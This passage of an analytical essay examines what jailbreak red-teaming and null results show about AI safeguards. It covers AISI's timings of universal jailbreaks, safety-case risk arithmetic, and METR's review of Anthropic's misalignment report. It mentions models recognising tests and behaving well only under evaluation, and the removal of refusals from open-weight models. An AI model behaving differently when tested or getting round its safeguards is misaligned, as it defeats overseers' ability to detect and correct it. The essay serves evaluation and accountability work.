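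Both could be right, because FAR.AI tried fixed combinations of mostly public techniques and could easily have missed a new one. A jailbreak could also produce a few alarming answers without being universal by FAR.AI's definition. To compare the two results, someone would have to run Pliny's method on FAR.AI's requests and score the replies with FAR.AI's judge. Until then, Pliny's claim is a reason to examine the two models that resisted FAR.AI's attacks more closely, but it doesn't refute FAR.AI's result.

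### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures progress differently. Its red team poses as an attacker and records how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. The team keeps going until it succeeds, so it doesn't have to interpret a null result. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the team says it has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested.

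The time needed to jailbreak some systems has risen sharply. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier model in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique, but the later one took over seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

The fortyfold increase comes from only two systems, and search time depends partly on luck. An expert may find the right idea in the first hour or the twentieth. If the two systems were equally hard to break and success were equally likely in every minute of work, the second search would still take at least 40 times as long as the first about 2% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the true increase could be far from fortyfold. The later system also required a new technique, which is separate evidence that it was stronger.

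The improvement is also uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, gives a jailbreak time of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also reports that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Anyone with the weights can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals and switch off separate classifiers. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences, not to the models' general ability.

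*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reports that AISI's team more recently got OpenAI's newest chatbot to provide hacking tips in about six hours. Hacking has many more legitimate uses than biological weapons do, so it is harder to block without annoying ordinary users. The May figure therefore shouldn't be combined with the other figures to conclude that progress has stopped at six or seven hours. Six hours would be a large improvement on the 10 minutes that Davies gave for harms outside biology, if the tests were otherwise alike.

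Another weakness of expert time as a measure of safety is that it can drop suddenly. The 10-minute break was quick because somebody had already discovered the technique and made it public. A jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours to invent might take a novice a few minutes to copy. Expert time therefore measures the difficulty for the first attacker, and the difficulty for later attackers depends on whether the first one shares the method and how soon the developer responds.

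AISI expects novices to need far longer than its experts did to develop a similar attack, but that gap may narrow as language models like GPT-Red make expert methods easier to use.

### From a test result to a safety case

A company that knows its safeguard takes experts seven hours to break still has to decide whether seven hours is enough. In *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025), AISI recommends that developers start by stating what the safeguards must achieve, and against whom. They should then describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they meet the requirement, plan how to keep checking after release, and explain why all this is sufficient. Stating the requirement first makes it harder for developers to decide, after seeing a test result, that it was good enough.

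A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer. The developer first has a red team estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. It then puts that estimate into a model of how many people would attempt something harmful, how many the extra effort would deter, and how much the AI system would help the rest. The model produces an estimate of risk that the developer can update while the system is in use.

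An example with invented numbers shows how such an argument works. Suppose 1,000 people a year want a model's help with a serious crime, and one in 1,000 of those who get it commits the crime successfully. If the safeguards take 10 minutes to break, perhaps half of the 1,000 persist and get the help, and the expected number of successful crimes is 0.5 a year. If the safeguards take seven hours to break and only 5% persist, the expected number falls to 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years.

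Suppose somebody publishes a working jailbreak, so that anyone can break the safeguards in 10 minutes until the developer fixes them. If the fix takes a week, the expected number for the year rises only slightly, to about 0.06. If it takes six months, the number rises to about 0.28, more than five times the original figure.

In this example, the speed of the response matters about as much as the strength of the safeguard. The developer needs evidence about how long people take to find a jailbreak, how quickly it would notice, and how soon it could repair the damage. It doesn't need to show that no jailbreak exists. Red-teaming can provide the first kind of evidence. The other two need different tests, such as planting a known jailbreak in live traffic and timing how long the developer takes to detect and block it.

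The numbers with the least support are usually those about how people behave. A red team can measure how long experts take, but nobody can test by experiment what share of would-be criminals will give up after seven hours. If the estimate assumes that 5% persist and the true share is 20%, the estimated risk is a quarter of the true risk, however well the red team did its work. A safety case at least lets others see this assumption and try different values.

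The same calculation gives a much worse result for developers of open weights, because they can't patch downloaded copies. Once somebody publishes a way around the safeguards, breaking them takes 10 minutes from then on.

### An outside review of a developer's argument

Companies now write arguments of this kind about real systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a long one about misalignment, which here means a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. Jailbreaks are a separate subject, but the misalignment argument also depends on searches that found little or nothing.

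One step in the argument is the claim that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic gives four reasons for this claim. Experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely. Experiments with training processes designed to produce it and an examination of the training the models actually received each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic also assessed the models directly and, based on what it found, considers undetected misalignment unlikely.

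In Bayesian terms, the first three arguments are mainly evidence about the prior, and the last is a null result whose value depends on how likely the testing was to detect a problem if there was one. Together they can support a stronger conclusion than any one alone, but only to the extent that they can fail independently. If models could recognise tests and behave well in them, this might have misled Anthropic when it assessed earlier models as well as the latest one. Two of the four arguments would then be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

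METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed, as its best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. But it based that view mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

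So METR accepted the conclusion while doubting the detection power of the searches behind it. An argument that depends on limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable, even if the searches keep finding nothing. Searches with known detection power could still support a safety argument for later models, as long as the developer measured that power again for each one.

OpenAI has also adopted safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that a model must now pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Separate reviews make sense because the people who can attack the model change at each stage. A search thorough enough for a few hundred employees may be far too small for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

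### Security theatre or bought time

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, ask whether red-teaming is a silver bullet or security theatre, meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. They compared published exercises and found that these differed in their purpose, which was often vague, and in what was tested, who tested it, with what resources, and what happened afterwards. They accept that red-teaming can be useful and that companies may do it well in private. They object to treating it as an answer to every risk when the public definition is so loose that almost any exercise qualifies.

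The history of Constitutional Classifiers partly answers the criticism that such testing is theatre, because the tests could embarrass their organiser and did. Sharma and colleagues defined a universal jailbreak, set a threshold for success, gave an interval for their estimate of red-teaming hours, and reported an error in their own system. Anthropic paid $55,000 to the four people who got through all eight questions in the public demo, and used what it learned from attacks to redesign the classifiers.

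The criticism applies better to short statements such as "extraordinarily strong" or "no critical severity jailbreak". These may summarise excellent work, but a reader who sees only the statement can't tell whether the work was excellent or poor, because a company could write the same words after an afternoon of testing.

Defenders of red-teaming can also reply that a safeguard can be useful even if it can be broken. AISI expects safeguards to fail eventually and doesn't think they will prevent all misuse, but it argues that strong defences on the most capable models can delay the time when a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. During this delay, which it calls an "adaptation buffer", governments and companies can prepare, for example by fixing software vulnerabilities before most attackers have a model that can find them.

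A claim that breaking a safeguard takes an expert at least 100 hours is a better argument than a claim of safety, because evidence can refute it. An expert who breaks the safeguard in ten hours proves the claim wrong. Herley's objection, that nothing can refute the claim that a safeguard is necessary, therefore doesn't apply here. Testers can also compare the hours required between versions.

But the argument works only if someone uses the delay. A week is valuable to a company that can change its classifiers in a day, but nearly worthless to a hospital that takes a year to update its software. The delay also protects against a harmful capability only until a model without good safeguards acquires it. If one leading model takes hundreds of hours to break and a similarly capable rival takes 10 minutes, most attackers will use the rival. Delay is a poor defence against harms that need only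 one success, because an attacker who gets a complete weapon design before the developer reacts still has it after the patch.

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Three weeks earlier, it had put Fable 5.2 on general release, relying on such filters. The two decisions can be consistent, since a more capable model does more damage when a filter fails, and a failure rate that was acceptable for one model may be too high for the next. But they suggest that a developer should say in advance which test result would make it hold a model back, as AISI's principles recommend. Otherwise, when releases resume, outsiders can't tell whether the filters have improved enough or the company has decided not to wait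 any longer.

### What to report with a null result

A reader needs some basic facts about a search to estimate its detection power. Each of the six below would have changed the interpretation of at least one result in this history.

| Fact to report | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Searchers who get more feedback, or who are exempt from bans, can find flaws that others would miss | Participants in Anthropic's public demo could have their answers graded automatically |
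| Budget | The number of attempts and hours limits how rare a flaw the search could have found | The production classifiers received about 198,000 queries, and the older design 695,000 |
| Skill | Experts may succeed where a larger crowd fails | Outside experts broke the two-stage classifiers after the bounty had found no universal jailbreak |
| Adaptivity | Blocking known attacks doesn't show that new ones will fail | The figure of over 99% for Fable 5's new classifier concerns a technique already reported to Anthropic |
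| Judge error | A judge that misses successes can produce a null result by itself | The demo's grader refused to grade 10% of submissions for one question |
| Date and version | Attacks improve, and developers change their systems and rules | Fable 5.1 permits some requests that Fable 5's safeguards restricted |

The budget should include the largest effort by any one person or program, as well as the total, because some jailbreaks need long, continuous work. The most useful evidence of the searchers' skill is what they have found in other systems. If a team broke the last five systems it tested and fails on the sixth, the failure is evidence about that system, but if the team has never broken anything, the failure may reflect only the team's lack of skill.

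Testers should report the judge's error rate for the particular model and kind of attack. They should also report near misses. An attack that got answers to five of eight questions is a warning sign, but testers who report only "no universal jailbreak" would leave it out.

Companies have a legitimate reason to withhold some of this, because a detailed account of an attack that nearly worked could help somebody make it work. But a developer can publish most of the six facts, including the number of hours, the number of queries, the judge's error rate and the date, without revealing much about the attacks.

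Someone outside the company could check the details that have to stay private. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to pass a law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). How much the audits add to public knowledge about null results will depend on whether auditors can examine the logs, failed attacks and judge's verdicts, or only confirm that the developer followed its own procedure. METR's review of Anthropic shows that this access can be important. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, METR concluded that the company's monitoring was probably weaker than the published evidence suggested.
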